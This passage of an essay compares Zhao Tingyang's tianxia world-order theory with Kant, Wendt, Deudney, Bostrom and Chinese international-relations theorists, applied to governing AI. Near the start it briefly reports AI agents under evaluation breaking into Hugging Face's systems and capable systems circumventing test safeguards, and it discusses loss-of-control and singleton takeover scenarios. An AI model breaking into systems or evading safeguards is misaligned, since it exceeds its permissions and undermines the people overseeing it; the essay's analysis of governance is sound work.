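The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by a resolution in August 2025, including a scientific panel of 40 members. The Assembly appoints the members, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither directs their work nor approves their findings. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it may not deal with military AI.

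The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. In September, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first short report on a single issue, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. This is close to Zhao's reason for wanting a world system, though he argues from coexistence and the panel argues from an actual event.

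The UN's AI panel resembles Zhao's scientific committee but has no veto. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies must keep scientists free from political influence while giving governments assessments that take account of political realities. He says this balance is fragile and that bodies forfeit their authority when they lose it. A veto would make the balance harder to keep, because governments would care much more about who sat on the committee.

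The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) describes as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The next session will be in New York in May 2027. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the co-chairs saw some convergence on the promise of AI and on the unequal computing power, data and skills that determine which countries benefit from it.

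The Dialogue, with 163 delegations, comes fairly close to leaving nobody outside. But it could include so many governments partly because it binds none of them. Zhao wants an equally broad institution that can overrule its members, and nobody has shown that 163 governments would join it.

### An agency on the nuclear model

Some governments want a body with more authority. In September 2026, heads of state and government led by Finland and Norway warned in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that capable systems had recently circumvented the safeguards in their tests. The statement had the backing of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier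 AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they also called for shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the models. Aguirre reports that President Trump, speaking at the UN the day after the statement, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The usual model for an oversight body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check nuclear material under agreements with individual states. Its board can report violators to the UN Security Council but cannot punish them. An AI agency on this model would be much weaker than Zhao's upper level, because each state would decide which obligations to accept.

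Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that such an agency is unlikely because a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify. He said that developers may keep advanced work secret, that AI has many users, and that the same software often serves both civilian and military purposes. He added that the technology spreads quickly and can be built into many systems.

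Kozyulin's objection is stronger against controls on the use of AI than against limits on training. Inspectors cannot watch everybody who has copied a model, but the largest training runs need huge data centers full of specialized chips, which are much easier to find. The license in the illustration may therefore be enforceable until developers can train dangerous systems on much less hardware.

### Inspection, sanctions and exit

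Zhao's upper level would reach further than any of these bodies. It would deal with nuclear weapons, and presumably with military AI, which the UN panel is not allowed to examine. It could bind the United States and China to decisions they disliked. It would also consult the public directly, whereas the UN and the IAEA answer to governments. But Zhao does not explain how it would discover violations, what it would do about them, or whether a member could leave.

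Without inspectors, the scientific committee would have to rely on what companies and governments chose to tell it. Zhao's account of expertise concerns what scientists know about a technology in general, but a regulator also needs to know what is happening in a particular building. Even prizewinning scientists cannot find that out without access.

Sanctions are hard for Zhao to justify in principle. He told the Berlin meeting that international politics consists of hostile strategies, such as deterrence, sanctions, intervention and war, and that these have never resolved a deep conflict. He could answer that a penalty under a shared constitution is not hostile, just as a fine from one's own government differs from a foreign blockade. This would be an advantage of internalization. But if a nuclear power refuses to accept the penalty, the authority must either give up or use the strategies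 he condemns.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, suggests a penalty that doesn't require a world government. He wants every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A group of large economies could do this without waiting for the US or China. Such a group would leave some countries outside, contrary to Zhao's principle, and the penalty would not stop a military project with no commercial products. But it would supply the enforcement that Zhao's design lacks, at least for commercial AI.

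Exit is the hardest of the three for a theory with no outside. Allowing states to leave would create an outside again, and a state is most likely to leave when a limit starts to harm its interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. If states may not leave, the authority must be ready to keep them in by force, although Zhao does not want to force anyone to join. Pfannkuche's suggestion that regions could keep different laws would reduce conflict over religion or family life. It would not work for the training of dangerous AI, because a region that exempted itself would still expose everyone else to the danger.

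## Tianxia compared with Kant and Western arguments for a world state

Zhao exaggerated when he told the Berlin meeting that Europe never had a concept of the world like tianxia and therefore tried to measure the world by the standards of the state. In the early fourteenth century Dante wanted a single monarch for all humanity, because a ruler who already possessed everything would have nothing left to covet. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre designed a federation of European princes, with a permanent congress and joint military action against any member who defied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes many such proposals. It also makes a fairer criticism than Zhao's, that the early modern proposals put Europe at the center of the world and did not treat other peoples as equals.

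### Kant's plan for peace

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote *Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty. Six preliminary articles forbid practices that make lasting peace impossible. States must immediately stop using assassins and interfering by force in each other's constitutions, but they may abolish their standing armies gradually.

Kant thinks neighbors without a common law are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because each is a constant threat to the others, so peace has to be established. His general rule is that all who can affect one another must live under some civil constitution. This is close to Zhao's internalization of the world, and Kant reached it without any Chinese sources.

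Three "definitive" articles then describe the peace itself. The first requires every state to be a republic, meaning a representative government that separates making laws from carrying them out. Kant argued that citizens will hesitate to start a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage, while a monarch can declare one casually. He distinguished a republic from a democracy, which he understood as direct rule by everyone and considered a form of despotism.

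The second article calls for a federation of free states, and Kant gives two reasons why it should not be a world state. One is that a state made up of nations is a contradiction, since nations that obeyed a single lawgiver would have become one nation. The other is that governments do not want a world state, even though he says reason requires a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. He settles for a "negative surrogate", an alliance that prevents war and gradually spreads but cannot compel its members, and he admits that war could still break out at any time. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads the federation as a stage on the way to a world republic.

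Hospitality, the subject of the third article, is a stranger's right to arrive in another country without meeting hostility. The hosts may turn him away if doing so will not destroy him, and he has no right to settle. Kant derives this right from humanity's common possession of the earth. Because the earth is a globe, people cannot spread out over it forever. He uses the right to condemn Europeans who treated America and Africa as lands without owners, and he calls China and Japan wise for restricting European visitors.

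In a supplement to the essay, Kant warns against a universal monarchy, in which one power has overcome all the others. He argues that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so this monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. It is less clear that the warning applies to a republic that free peoples have chosen to join.

### Whether Kantian peace needs similar societies

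Zhao says he trusted Kant's theory for a long time, until he found that it could not withstand the argument of the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington predicted in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations, such as the Western and the Islamic. Zhao and colleagues record his objection that Kantian peace works only among states with similar values, religions and political systems.

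He is right about political systems, at least in the long run, since Kant wants every state to become a republic. But none of Kant's nine articles requires a shared religion or culture. In the supplement, Kant says that differences of language and religion bring mutual hatred and pretexts for war, but he also finds them useful because they keep peoples from merging under one despot. He expects trade and growing culture to lead peoples toward agreement on the principles of peace. He doesn't count on shared virtue, since he thinks even a nation of devils could live under a good constitution if they were intelligent.

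Huntington's argument is more of a problem for Kant's claim that republics stay peaceful because their citizens dread the hardships of war. If citizens hate a foreign religion enough to accept those hardships, Kant can only hope for growing agreement. He also forbids anyone to turn other states into republics by force, so a federation of republics would have to wait for other states to become republics themselves. But Kant says that a powerful republic could be the nucleus to which other states attach themselves, and he doesn't clearly require them to become republics first. An AI agreement that includes China, where the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the executive, would need this looser reading.

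Zhao's own answer to Huntington relies partly on a Chinese tradition of nearly equal respect for every god, as he writes in his exchange with Debray. In Berlin he described an extended version of Pascal's wager, which he had discussed in a book written with the French anthropologist Alain Le Pichon. If prudence is a good reason to believe in God, as Pascal argued, it is an equally good reason to revere all the gods. A strict monotheist cannot accept this, because his God forbids him to revere the others. An order that depended on such an attitude would therefore require similarity in religion, and Zhao accuses Kant of demanding similarity. Compossibility requires only that believers can live in the same world. But that is close to ordinary religious toleration, which a Kantian republic also has room for.

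### The autonomous person and the relation

Hans Feger, who hosted the Berlin meeting, tried to draw the contrast between Kant and tianxia as sharply as possible. Kant starts from the individual, who is autonomous because he obeys a law his own reason gives him. Feger pointed out that Kant's theory of law and politics depends on this freedom, since nobody can hold a person responsible for an act he did not freely choose. Confucian thinkers start from a person at the center of widening circles of family, friends, community, state and cosmos. He has duties within these circles from birth and follows customs and rituals suited to particular relations. Feger added that the Confucian moral model stands at the top of the state hierarchy, which is how autocrats came to use Confucian ethics to maintain their rule.

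Zhao conceded much of this. He said that traditional Chinese philosophy has no concept of the individual as a political unit, and therefore no concept of autonomy. Laozi's units run from the person through the family, the village and the state to tianxia, but his "person" is a living being with experiences and moral duties, not a bearer of political rights. Zhao said that the lack of autonomy had brought China many disasters, and that Chinese philosophy should adopt the concept because a good society needs it.

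Zhao has not yet built this concession into his system. None of the three constitutional concepts mentions individual freedom. A world order could leave nobody outside, reduce hostility and make everyone better off without letting people choose where to live or what to study. Zhao suggested to Feger that there are three kinds of categorical imperative, Kant's term for a command that binds unconditionally. One is Kant's own, for the individual. Another covers what people must agree on to deal with each other, such as not using a private language in conversation. The third governs relations, as in Zhao's revised Golden Rule. He did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

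Kant and Zhao do conflict on human rights. Kant calls freedom and equality inborn and inalienable, while Zhao treats rights as granted in advance and says a person can forfeit them by violating the rights of others. He defends this with the case of a murderer sentenced to seven years, which he says absurdly equates seven years in prison with a whole life. Yet he also supports abolishing the death penalty, so he does not want the murderer to lose the right to life completely.

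Zhao thinks that duties are logically prior to rights, because a duty entails a right but a right does not strictly entail a duty. Many legal theorists hold that the two go together, so if a prisoner has a right not to be tortured, his guards have a duty not to torture him. Zhao's underlying complaint, a reasonable one, seems to be that people can claim rights without accepting duties of their own. But if rights are conditional, somebody has to decide when a person has forfeited one. A government could decide that a dissident's speech violates the rights of others and then treat his own right to speak as void, which is a power that inalienable rights are meant to deny it.

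### Two kinds of cosmopolitanism

Robin Celikates compared tianxia with cosmopolitanism, the view that people are in some sense citizens of the world. He distinguished two political versions. Global-justice cosmopolitans want everyone to belong to a common system for distributing wealth and opportunities. Some argue that trade and other global systems have made all people dependent on each other. Others argue that all people have equal dignity, so nationality should not decide what anyone is owed. Global-democracy cosmopolitans want political institutions for the whole world, perhaps with a parliament and a court. They usually prefer a federation because they share Kant's fear of despotism.

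Celikates thought tianxia was a genuinely cosmopolitan ideal, unusual in starting from neither the nation-state nor the isolated individual. But his question about who decides what harmony requires also applied to the common good. If Zhao defines the common good in advance, tianxia is a moral ideal rather than a political one, because people with deeply different values will disagree about the definition, and one fixed beforehand cannot settle their disagreement.

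Zhao replied that tianxia is neither a world state nor a society of world citizens, and that its justification is political rather than ethical. He argued that it would bring peace, stability and a more efficient world economy, and that any ethical value would be a by-product. He wants to define political values by what makes coexistence possible.

But most serious disputes are about how to rank options that are all compatible with coexistence. Coexistence is possible with strict limits on AI and slower medical progress, or with looser limits and faster progress. Somebody has to choose between them, and the conditions of coexistence do not determine the choice, so Celikates's question remains unanswered.

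Zhao is not a global-justice cosmopolitan, because he does not expect incomes to be equal worldwide in the foreseeable future. He is closer to global democracy than he admits. His smart democracy would give every person a vote on world questions, and people who vote on a political body's laws are normally its citizens. His argument that world citizens cannot exist before there is a political world implies only that they don't exist yet.

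### Recognition and the inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that a world state will eventually form, and guesses that it will take less than a century. His argument has three main premises:

- People and groups want recognition, meaning that others acknowledge them as independent subjects with rights. They will often risk their lives for it.
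- Without a common government they can fight over recognition, and mutual fear drives them to develop ever more destructive weapons, which make fighting less and less tolerable.
- An order that denies some people equal recognition is unstable, because they will keep struggling against it.

Wendt concludes that the world will keep changing until a world state recognizes everybody. States would first treat each other as enemies, then form a society with rules, and later defend each other collectively. His argument relies on the desire for recognition because fear alone might not lead states to unite. Nuclear powers that deter each other may prefer a permanent standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

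As evidence of a trend, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BCE, compared with fewer than 200 when he wrote. He acknowledges that the number rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. The independence movements support his claim that people will fight for recognition, but they fought for states of their own. In *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) replied that a world state is not inevitable, because human choices can still change the course of history. Wendt (2015) still defended the thesis in a talk ten years later.

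Zhao would agree with much of this. Wendt holds that a person becomes a self only through others, which is nearly the same as Zhao's claim that coexistence precedes existence. They also agree about conquest. Wendt expects that a world conqueror who did not recognize his victims would face revolts until the world split up again, and Zhao thinks that nobody has tianxia without the people's hearts. But Zhao thinks people have to choose a world order from among those that are possible, and he does not claim that history guarantees any outcome.

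A more serious difference between them concerns equality. In Berlin, Neuhäuser asked how tianxia would secure equal respect for each person. He argued that respect within their own family or nation no longer satisfies people, because digital communication now lets them compare themselves with the whole world. Zhao replied that tianxia must respect each individual's prepaid rights and give every culture room to develop, but he called equality an unclear concept and warned against taking it too far. If Wendt is right, an order that left equal standing unclear would continue to face rebellion.

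Wendt's definition of a world state also makes it harder for Zhao to deny that tianxia is one. It requires a legitimate procedure for making binding decisions about organized violence, and the means to enforce them. It doesn't require a single army or president, and members could keep their own cultures and local politics. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended worldwide, would qualify. Zhao gives his upper level responsibility for world peace and nuclear weapons. If that level could enforce its decisions on those matters, it would be a world state by Wendt's definition; otherwise, it would have much the same weakness that Zhao criticizes in the UN.

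### Nuclear weapons and the missing outsider

Wendt takes part of his argument from Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) describes a school of thought that began with the atomic bomb. Its members believe that such a large change in destructive power requires an equally large change in the political order. Some want a world state, while others fear that it would become totalitarian.

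As Wendt explains it, a state exists to protect its people, and the size it needs to do so depends on how destructive weapons are and how far they reach. Gunpowder and artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories. National borders now offer as little protection against nuclear missiles as castle walls did against artillery, so states can no longer reliably protect anyone by themselves.

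But Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, says that nuclear weapons also block the two usual routes to a larger state. One was conquest, but it is now much easier to destroy a rival than to conquer it. The other was union against an outside enemy, which humanity lacks unless people colonize space. This is a problem for Zhao, who counts it as an advantage that the world as a whole has no outside, because an outside threat is one of the things that have made people accept a common government. A hostile super AI might supply that threat, but it could be too late to act by the time governments were frightened enough to unite.

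Deudney therefore looks for a world government that is not a world state. He argues in *Bounding Power* that security requires avoiding the extremes of anarchy and hierarchy, and that people can do this through restraints that bind all sides. For example, a world agency could hold part of the codes for launching nuclear weapons, so that no government could fire them on its own.

Deudney's proposal is the Western one most like tianxia, since it also adds common authority without creating a master. His sources are republican, however, and he fears concentrated power, whoever holds it. He therefore considers how control should be divided, while Zhao focuses on reducing hostility and says little about how the parts of his system would check one another.

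The history of nuclear weapons is a warning to both. Deudney once thought that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock states into reform, but by 2016 he feared it might only start another arms race. In his 2024 chapter, he writes that arms control considerably reduced the danger but then unraveled because states did not persist with it. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that states' attachment to their identities is an obstacle to common security, but also an opportunity if they can change how they see themselves.

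### One authority for dangerous technologies

Deudney doubts that any state will regain the overwhelming superiority that conquest requires. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, thinks a breakthrough in AI could provide that superiority. A group with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop everyone else from catching up.

A "singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually. A singleton could solve problems that separate powers cannot, such as arms races, but if it went bad, a whole civilization would go bad with it, and nobody could emigrate or learn from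 a better-run neighbor.

Bostrom later proposed that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless people govern the world much more effectively than they do now. The online post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* identifies two gaps to close. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their national interests conflict. Bostrom sees this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing.

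Zhao also thinks that unlimited technological progress is a gamble with everyone's future, but his upper level mainly addresses the second gap. If a small group could build a catastrophic AI system, somebody would have to watch what people do inside each country, where Zhao leaves decisions to the state. He told Neuhäuser that the internet already allows people's privacy and freedom to be violated at any moment. Bostrom is more open about what people would have to give up for safety.

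One kind of singleton resembles tianxia. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers favor one another, so that it becomes in everyone's interest to adopt it. Zhao's imitation test suggests that relational rationality might spread in this way. But Bostrom adds that people must be able to monitor and enforce compliance, a condition missing from Zhao's test.

Bostrom's argument also gives reason to doubt Kant's expectation that a universal despotism would fall apart because its laws would weaken over such a large territory. Modern communications have greatly reduced the problem of distance, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a bad singleton permanent.

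### When a state refuses

All four Western writers agree with Zhao that some dangers are too great for separate states to handle, though Kant was thinking only of war. They differ over whose consent a common order needs. Kant holds that a free person obeys only laws he could have consented to. This does not require an actual vote, so Kant is closer to Zhao's *minxin* than his reputation suggests. But Kant asks what a free and equal citizen could accept, while Zhao asks what people need. Wendt expects people to accept a world state as legitimate once it recognizes them. A singleton could exist without anyone's consent.

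Suppose a nuclear power refuses a limit on AI training that everybody else considers necessary. Under Kant's plan, the others could argue with it and defend themselves, but they could not force it to accept their laws, because he thinks states have outgrown that kind of compulsion. Wendt's world state could order it to comply and send national armies to enforce this. Deudney would divide control beforehand, which for AI might mean chips that cannot run the largest training jobs without another party's permission. A singleton would overrule the state, rightly or wrongly.

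Zhao's upper level would have binding authority, like Wendt's world state, and states would join it voluntarily, as in Kant's federation. A government that expects to win the AI race may see no reason to join.

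## Chinese international relations theories on AI competition

The great powers may still find some order among themselves even if they will not join a world system. The political scientists Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, former China Foreign Affairs University president Qin Yaqing, and Ren Xiao of Fudan University each have a theory of how this could happen. Like Zhao, they draw on Chinese thought, but their theories do not include the authority above the state that he proposes.

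### Whether there is a Chinese School

Many scholars group these theories with tianxia as the "Chinese School" of international relations. Chinese scholars began to study Western theorists such as Morgenthau closely after the country opened up in the late 1970s, and in 1987 officials and scholars at a seminar in Shanghai called for a Chinese theory of international relations. In the 2000s many Chinese scholars took the English School as a model. Its mostly British members study the rules that states share, and they had shown that a national tradition could win recognition alongside the American one. Qin suggested in 2005 that a Chinese school might form around the question of how China can peacefully join the world.

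Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024), in *Reconceptualizing International Order*, report that Yan is skeptical of the project because he wants theories that apply to every state. They largely agree, and refer to "Chinese theories" in the plural. Yan, Qin and Ren all studied abroad and developed their theories in response to Western ones. Yan adapts the realism of Morgenthau's generation, while Qin translated Wendt's main book into Chinese and argues with it.

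The label "Chinese School" describes where these theories come from better than what they claim. The theorists share some broad ideas, for instance that relationships matter and that an international order should respect differences between states. But they disagree about how much sovereignty states should keep and whether one state should lead, which are things a government negotiating over AI needs to know.

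### Yan and the leading state

Yan's theory, "moral realism", begins, like Hobbes's, with states that have no common authority and readily use force. Yan thinks only the most powerful state can bring order, and that it must first obey the accepted moral norms of its time. Other states then copy it, and its good conduct gives it the authority to reward those that keep the norms and punish those that break them. Yan calls this "humane authority", an idea he takes largely from Xunzi. He uses "hegemon" for a leading state that applies one standard to its allies and another to its rivals.

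A great power that behaves well gains support at home and abroad, so two competing powers each have a self-interested reason to behave better than the other. In his forecasts, Yan describes this advantage as "strategic credibility", roughly other states' trust that a power will keep its commitments.

Xiong and colleagues object that states will not necessarily adopt moral policies, even if those policies bring good results. Yan also assumes that everyone already accepts certain norms. That is plausible for the norm of keeping treaties, but governments have not agreed on which AI systems nobody should build, so there is not yet a norm that a state could earn credit for obeying.

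### Qin and the relationship

Qin thinks Western theorists learned from Hegel to see opposites as locked in conflict until one absorbs the other or something new replaces both. He prefers the Daoist idea of yin and yang, in which opposites depend on each other and can turn into one another. In his theory, states' relationships shape their interests, which are not fixed beforehand. For example, what France wanted from Germany in 1914 was very different from what it wanted in 1964.

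Order is therefore an unending process of bargaining, concession and adjustment. Its purpose is to keep the relationship going and to build trust through decent conduct. Qin's examples include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members have kept meeting for decades even when the meetings achieved little. He wants relationships to supplement formal rules, not replace them. Xiong and colleagues point out that he does not explain how to combine the two. He also says that culture determines which of them a state prefers, which makes a worldwide combination less likely.

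Close relationships between states can still turn hostile. China and the Soviet Union were allies with a common ideology in the 1950s, but by 1969 their soldiers were fighting on the border. Qin can argue that the two sides managed the relationship badly, but he then needs a way to recognize good management before the outcome is known.

### Ren and the uses of difference

Ren and several colleagues in Shanghai borrow the term "symbiosis" from biology. Ren objects that the American-led order expects states to become alike, ideally all liberal democracies, before they can fully cooperate. He calls this "homogeneous symbiosis" and blames it for many conflicts, because strong states press the others to change. He prefers "heterogeneous symbiosis", in which states accept their differences as permanent and find them useful. Xiong and colleagues compare it to an orchestra, which needs different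 instruments.

Ren agrees with liberal economists that countries gain by specializing and trading, but he drops the liberal condition that reliable partners should be democracies. He also keeps sovereignty and non-intervention. He and his colleagues treat the old East Asian tribute system as a precedent, but Xiong and colleagues find them vague about how such an order would arise today.

### Where they differ from Zhao

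| Theory | What creates order | Hierarchy | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's moral realism | The example, rewards and punishments of a leading state | One state openly leads | Remains the main actor |
| Qin's relational theory | Continual adjustment of relationships | No fixed ranking, though partners may be unequal | Survives, but its relationships shape its interests |
| Ren's symbiosis theory | Mutual dependence among different states | Equal respect, with different roles | Keeps full sovereignty |
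| Zhao's tianxia | A world institution that includes everyone and solves common problems | A world level above states on global matters | Keeps its domestic affairs |

Zhao and Ren disagree most about sovereignty. Zhao finds today's international organizations too weak, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that one could imagine tianxia as these organizations with enough power to bind even the strongest states. Ren, by contrast, would keep outsiders out of domestic politics. Yan differs from Zhao mainly in putting a state at the top, which Zhao says his own system does not do.

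Qin seems closest to Zhao, whose relational rationality also starts from relationships. But Zhao puts the whole before its members, as a family might put its shared welfare before any one relative's wishes, while Qin wants to balance the two without putting either first.

All four theorists are more concerned with differences between states than with differences within them. Under Ren's principle of non-intervention, other states should not interfere if a government uses AI to monitor a religious minority. Xiong and colleagues warn that minorities in such an order may demand states of their own, since only states would have their differences recognized.

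### What each theory implies for an AI limit

The following applications are inferences from the general theories; Yan, Qin and Ren have not proposed them. Suppose the United States and China both come to think that training runs above a certain size are dangerous.

If Yan is right, one of the two powers could publicly stop racing first and let other countries verify that it had. Countries that fear the technology would then align more closely with that power, and its rival would lose support if it kept racing. In the race game described earlier, racing always brings a state one point more than restraint, so the support of other countries would have to be worth more than one point to change its decision. Support could easily be worth that much when the prize is a larger share of the chatbot market. This is much less likely when each government thinks the winner might gain permanent military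 superiority, because the goodwill of other countries would then offer little protection.

Qin's theory supports regular contact between the two countries' regulators and laboratories, without waiting for a treaty. Officials who have dealt with each other for years can better tell a misunderstanding from a violation. In terms of the same game, contact would raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. But such trust takes years to build, and in Gan's model the time available to respond to cheating shrinks as computing power grows.

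Ren's approach suits the many AI questions on which states can safely differ. China can require its chatbots to avoid certain political subjects, and Brazil can choose not to, without endangering each other. A catastrophic training run is different because the harm would cross borders. Ren could reply that states may accept one narrow common limit without becoming alike. But states would still have to let foreigners inspect their data centers, and under his principles each state would be free to refuse.

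Zhao's world authority would avoid this last problem by binding everyone, if governments ever agreed to create it. The three other theories require less of governments, so they are more relevant to the years before such an authority exists.

### Yan on digital rivalry

Yan's 2013 book *Inertia of History* forecast a world with two leading powers, the United States and China, by 2023. His article "Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age" appeared in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics* (Volume 13, Issue 3, Autumn 2020). "Bipolar" here means that two powers are far ahead of all others.

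He explained the idea in a conversation at Harvard that autumn, which the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age* describes. He said the Soviet Union and the United States had competed over ideology, while China and the United States compete for digital superiority. He expected labels such as "digitalized" and "under-connected" to replace ones such as "the West". He predicted that most countries would hedge, cooperating with China on some matters and with the United States on others.

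The Chinese government promotes a "multipolar" world with several centers of power, but Yan called this "a wish, not a reality" in remarks translated in Sinification's *Yan Xuetong on Trump, US-China and the World in 2034 (Part 2)*.

Yan's recent work is more pessimistic about technology. In *A Counter-globalization Order with Historical Regression*, he argues that the major powers are all reducing their dependence on one another and that their technologies will separate further. He thinks unmanned weapons that use AI may reduce deaths among soldiers but increase them among civilians, which would encourage more attacks.

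*China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Jia, 2026) presents in English a summary of Yan's forecasts for 2035, which he published in January 2026. Yan writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might act against human will, and that the consequences could be as severe as a nuclear winter. He thinks China and the United States may agree on norms for developing and using AI by 2035. They would negotiate mainly with each other and then ask other countries to accept the result, much as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear non-proliferation.

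The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely while other members promised never to acquire any. An AI agreement modeled on it might let American and Chinese companies keep the strongest systems while everyone else agreed not to build them. It could reduce the danger considerably, but it would divide the world into insiders and outsiders, which tianxia is supposed to prevent.

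Yan is fairly confident that the two powers will avoid war, because their armed forces will be more equal, making each more cautious. He still expects an intense arms race. Roussel and colleagues found that states are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are nearly level, so the equality that discourages war could make an AI accident more likely.

Yan's forecasts about which countries will adopt whose technology also fit poorly with his theory. He thinks that by 2035 other states may trust China's commitments more than America's, since American policy can reverse with each election. If credibility decided which technical standards states adopt, many of them should then choose China's. But Yan expects Japan to choose American standards because it needs American military protection, Brazil to choose Chinese ones largely because it fears American interference, and Russia to turn to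 China because it has few other partners. These are sensible guesses, but they depend on who protects and who threatens each country, so a realist with no interest in morality could have made them too.

### What establishment scholars say in public

In 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed a conversation on AI governance with Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan. Tracking People's Daily provides the text and a translation in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. The three are pessimistic about a grand bargain. Xue says that the leading countries in AI are competing instead of cooperating, and blames "a few countries" for trying to monopolize the technology. He also says there is no agreement on which red lines AI development needs, which is also a problem for Yan's theory.

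Tang says officials increasingly rely on AI to inform their decisions, and he worries that the companies that control the models may not give them complete or objective information. A government might therefore use a company's own product to help regulate that company. Tang also says AI is hard to govern because computing power, algorithms, data and models are less tangible than traded goods. This is less true of computing power, which needs large data centers.

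Song expects little enthusiasm from countries that have not yet felt AI's effects, and resistance from companies that want profits. He would start with military AI, where the risks are greatest, and with health care and disaster relief, where everybody benefits. Tang suggests that the major powers build shared systems to monitor carbon emissions and give early warning of epidemics.

Their remarks are closest to Ren's theory, though they do not cite it. All three want states with different systems to take part as equals, and Song wants AI to make room for all civilizations. Tang warns the AI powers not to export models that carry their own values and make poorer countries dependent on them. None of the three proposes an authority above the state, and all support the United Nations. Song regards talks between two or a few countries as a useful supplement to the UN's work, whereas Yan expects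 the two powers to do most of that work themselves and other countries to follow.

The conversation shows what senior scholars are willing to say in an official newspaper, where they quote Xi Jinping and criticize Washington without naming it, but not what they tell the government in private. Other Chinese writers are openly competitive. The political economist Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI early. His plan would create much the same dependence that Tang warns against.

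Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun criticize their whole discipline in *人工智能与国际关系学* ("Artificial Intelligence and International Relations", 2025). They argue that scholars simplify states into rational actors and lose sight of the people in them, while engineers build machines that resemble people but cannot experience kindness or intelligence from within. They want scholars to study the welfare, feelings and morality of individuals. The criticism applies to Yan and Ren, who mostly theorize about states, and to some extent to Zhao, although his voting scheme gives individuals a say.

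### Dependence as a brake

Scholars have also applied symbiosis theory directly to AI. Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor at Fudan, asks in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?") whether AI makes war between China and the United States more likely. The "trap" is the idea that a rising power's growth and an established power's fear tend to bring war. Cai answers that AI strengthens both the rivalry and the ties that restrain it, and calls the result "symbiotic competition". She cites Su Changhe, one of the founders of symbiosis theory.

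She describes three ties. No country can make advanced AI chips alone, since they depend on American design software, Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials, and Taiwanese and South Korean factories. China is the largest market for chips. Both countries also face common dangers, and their researchers belong to one technical community.

Cai's own figures show how lopsided the first tie is. She cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. The United States and its allies also control more than 90 percent of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and Washington has used this position to restrict sales to China. Huawei responded by developing its own AI processors. Dependence can therefore restrain a rivalry while both sides expect the dependence to last, but one side can also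 use it against the other, and a country that has experienced this will try to become independent. Cai advises China to improve its own technology while deepening cooperation, but her economic argument for peace weakens as China's technology improves.

### Comparing the theories with events

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, 2026). President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a page from CISS, a security center at Tsinghua.

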